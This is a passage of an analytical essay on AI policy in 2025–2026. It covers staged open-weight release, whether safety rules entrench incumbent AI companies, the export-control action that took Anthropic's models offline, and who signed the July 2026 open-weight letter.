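Outsiders could not check much of this at first. The day after the release, Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. He also noted that the company was holding back the weights of the smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it finished testing them. The company released them by the end of the month.

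The other half of the approach is to ask whether society is ready for a model. For Thinking Machines, this includes whether organizations can fix their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built good defensive tools. The company gives no measure of readiness, so it would have to use its own judgement. It also acknowledges that defenders need access to a capable model to prepare for it, but wider access also helps attackers.

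It proposes releasing powerful models in stages. A company might first let people use a model only through a service it monitors, then let them fine-tune it on the company's servers, and give vetted defenders access along the way. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The company could withdraw access at any of these stages, but not after publishing the weights, so a staged release helps only if the dangers show up before then.

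*A Safe Path to Open Weights* names no individual authors, so it does not show whether Chintala wrote or endorsed it. As chief technology officer, he probably knew of the approach, but his own remarks on open models don't set out conditions for releasing one.

A company can test its own models and oppose a law requiring such tests without contradicting itself. It may think that the science of testing is too young to write into a statute, or that officials would demand the wrong tests and be slow to change them, whereas it can revise its own procedure in a week. The checks on Inkling may not have been entirely voluntary. If its training compute is indeed just above the European threshold, the AI Act already required the company to evaluate the model.

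Still, a company that runs these checks concedes that releasing a model can be dangerous in itself, before anyone has misused it, and that a developer can learn something useful about the danger in advance. It also accepts that it is sometimes right to keep the weights private for now. The remaining dispute is whether anyone else should be able to insist on the checks. Thinking Machines can hold back its own next model, but it cannot stop a less careful competitor from publishing a similar one without testing it.

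## Whether safety rules protect the largest AI companies from competitors

A law could require every developer to run the kind of tests that Thinking Machines chose to run on Inkling. Critics suspect that established companies would welcome such a law because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. This suspicion fits much of what Chintala has said, though he is not known to have voiced it. In July 2023 he talked about open and closed AI on *Exploring PyTorch and Open-Source Communities*, a podcast from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. The published summary does not mention regulation, but there is no transcript alongside it, so he may have touched on the subject.

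### Power and trust

Chintala's closest recorded comment on this question comes from his March 2024 interview with Latent Space, where he worried about power concentrating in two or three providers. He added that methods kept inside a closed lab do not advance humanity and only improve one company's chances in a winner-takes-all race.

He also traced people's disagreement over safety to "innate biases from their childhood". He thought people who grew up trusting their society tend to see closed models as safer, while those who grew up assuming their government was corrupt tend to favour open ones. He admitted that this theory might be a little controversial, and said he firmly favoured open models himself.

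The theory is plausible, but Chintala offered no evidence for it, and a person's childhood does not easily explain why they later change their mind. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, which at first promised to share its work. In March 2023 he said of that openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). His reasons for keeping models closed were how powerful he expected AI to become and how many companies were now competing with OpenAI.

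Even if a large survey confirmed the pattern, it would only explain why people hold their views. Someone who distrusts officials because of how he grew up can still be right that they will write bad rules, and someone from a well-run country can be right that a published model will help terrorists. The theory applies to Chintala as much as to his opponents, so it gives no reason to side with him. Deciding whether to side with him requires comparing the harm people do with open weights to the harm a few companies could do if nobody else had comparable models.

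Distrust also doesn't clearly lead to openness. A person who thinks officials are corrupt will expect big companies to buy the rules they want. But a person who distrusts the companies just as much has little reason to let them judge the safety of their own models.

Chintala discussed the barrier to small developers in terms of money. At the Lightspeed event in June 2024, Michael Mignano asked whether anyone could compete with Meta on open models when each one cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Chintala replied that smarter models currently seemed to need more data and compute, but that this would stop working at some point. If he is right that money is the barrier, safety rules keep small firms out only to the extent that they add to costs that are already very high.

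Chintala then worked for Meta, one of the few companies that could pay the cost of complying with safety rules. Meta expected free releases to improve its own products. He was also an investor in Runway, an AI video startup. These interests do not make him wrong about concentrated power, but Meta was itself an incumbent and stood to gain if the law did not restrict open releases.

### Motive, honesty and effect

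The best-known version of the capture argument in 2023 came from investors. Mollman reports that Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, had a conference audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Gurley quoted the economist George Stigler, who held that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. He also cited Tropos Networks, a company Benchmark had backed, whose technology could provide free wi-fi across a city centre. When Philadelphia took an interest, Gurley said, lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect those companies, and other states followed.

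Gurley thought the same thing was happening in AI. He pointed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked the US Senate for regulation that May. Gurley also accused incumbents of spreading a negative message about open source because it was their biggest threat. Marc Andreessen, whose firm also invests in startups, warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Mollman notes that such investors may profit if their startups can challenge the leading companies.

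Companies may ask for safety rules in order to exclude rivals. They may be lying when they say they worry about safety. The rules may also exclude rivals whatever anyone intended. These are separate claims, but people often argue for one with evidence for another.

Internal documents would be the best evidence that a company wants to exclude rivals. Without them, one can look at which rules the company supports. A company that wanted a barrier would favour duties it could easily meet and resist exemptions for small firms. Altman's testimony is ambiguous. He told senators he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things." The companies' later conduct fits the theory less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although they could have afforded its safeguards more easily than anyone else.

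Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences AI policy in the United States. The experts mainly worried that companies would get weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. On that view, a campaign against regulation deserves as much suspicion as one for it.

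Proving dishonesty is harder still, because it requires evidence of what people believe. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, replied in 2023 that the worry about safety was older than the products it supposedly protected. His point has some support, since OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when it had almost nothing to sell. However, people can sincerely believe in a danger and also notice that the remedy is good for business. Sutskever said in the same March 2023 interview that competition was then a more important reason for secrecy than safety. But he was explaining why OpenAI kept its own work private, which a company can do without asking for any law.

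An honest company can still support a law that ruins its competitors, so the law's effect should matter more to a legislator than its supporters' motives. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and pointed out that challengers were also asking for government intervention.

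### What compliance costs

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for outside testers, a safety team and lawyers, at a total cost of $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but a quarter of the budget of a startup that spends $20 million. The startup would have to cut engineers or computing time to pay for it, which would help the larger company compete against it.

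In 2023, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, replied that rules with a high threshold bind only companies with enormous amounts of capital. Moskovitz had a financial interest because he had invested in Anthropic, but he is right about the arithmetic. The startup in the example could not afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rules would not apply to it. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom $5 million would be less than 1% of revenue.

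This is a good answer to the complaint about compliance costs, as long as regulators raise the threshold when large training runs become cheap. But it does not help a small company that builds on someone else's model. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* argues that free software lets underdogs challenge incumbents, and notes that the first version of Facebook ran entirely on free software. Startups, like Chintala's student in India, lose out when a law leads a large developer to keep its weights private, even if the law exempts the startups themselves.

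AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured how they affect competition. The best comparison may be the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used, for example to show advertisements or count visitors. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from growth in the relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

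A rule can help incumbents that did not ask for it. Facebook and Google had no reason to want a strict privacy law, yet their share of this market grew. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018 and persisted only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

The comparison with AI is loose. The GDPR has no threshold that exempts small vendors, whereas the American laws on frontier models exempt small developers. The websites were also choosing which vendors to trust with their visitors' data, and well-known ones may have seemed safer. Similarly, if a law made hospitals or banks responsible for the AI models they use, their lawyers might insist on a well-known supplier. Such a law would regulate how AI is used, so regulating applications would not necessarily prevent market concentration either.

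### The government against Anthropic

The events of 2026 complicate the claim that safety rules protect incumbents. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework through which the government could access leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5.

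The restriction depended on users' nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce that on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. Earlier export controls had covered chips, and this was the first aimed at particular AI models. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, said that other models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capability, and warned that the precedent could halt new releases across the industry. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in the title of a 2026 analysis.

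Anthropic had long supported safety rules, but this one hurt it badly. That counts against the view that government control of models automatically protects the market leaders. It does not refute the regulatory capture argument, because Anthropic did not ask for this order, and the most obvious beneficiary was another incumbent, OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

The episode also points to a danger besides compliance costs. When officials decide case by case, with no published standard, companies have reason to seek their favour, and rich companies can do more to win it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a political committee supporting President Trump. Nothing on record connects this donation to the action against Anthropic, but a published threshold like California's leaves officials less room to grant favours.

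### Who signed the July letter

The next dispute began when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban US companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups responded with the open letter that Microsoft later hosted. They argued that open weights strengthen competition, and that closed models leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Chintala had made a very similar argument two years earlier, though he had no known part in the letter.

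Some commentators drew conclusions from which companies had not signed. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and would gain most from a crackdown. Lü (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, interpreted OpenAI's absence as a defence of its commercial position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google both signed within days.

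The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic and Thinking Machines were not among them. But Thinking Machines was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to seek regulatory support for open models, so its absence from the letter is weak evidence about its views.

| Company | Relevant business interest | Position in July 2026 |
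|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells the chips that run open and closed models | Signed at once |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing power and owns a stake in OpenAI | Signed at once |
| Meta | Can undercut rivals' paid models with free ones | Signed at once |
| Google and OpenAI | Offer mostly closed models | Signed within days |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models | Did not sign, but opposed a ban |
| Thinking Machines | Helps customers adapt open models | Did not sign, but joined Nvidia's alliance |

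The first signatories had much to gain. Lü points out that more open models mean more demand for Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion over five years on its own open models. Microsoft could sell computing power to open developers and avoid depending on a single closed supplier. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz needed open models because most startups cannot afford to train a large model. OpenAI and Google risked little by signing, since the letter did not commit them to releasing anything.

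On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected accusations that he was trying to shield the company's closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his statement (Anthropic, 2026), he conceded that a ban on open-weight AI would protect American AI companies from competitors, but wrote that "that has never been my goal". He also thought a ban would achieve little, because it would restrict legitimate American businesses, and terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be among them.

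Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would slow some of Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to examine the security argument closely but does not make it wrong. He also cited with approval industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, an exemption that a company trying to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to want.

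The tests could still affect open and closed developers differently. Suppose tests show that two equally capable models could help someone make a biological weapon once their safeguards are removed. The closed developer might satisfy the regulator by monitoring users and blocking suspicious requests. The open developer cannot monitor copies that other people run, so it would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself or keep the weights private. Amodei would say that the open model is treated differently because it poses a greater risk, and he may be right. But this treatment would also leave customers with fewer alternatives to closed models like Anthropic's.

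A day after his statement, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down their own employers' most important work, which would be surprising if the concern about safety were only a pretext, although a slowdown might suit whichever company was ahead at the time.
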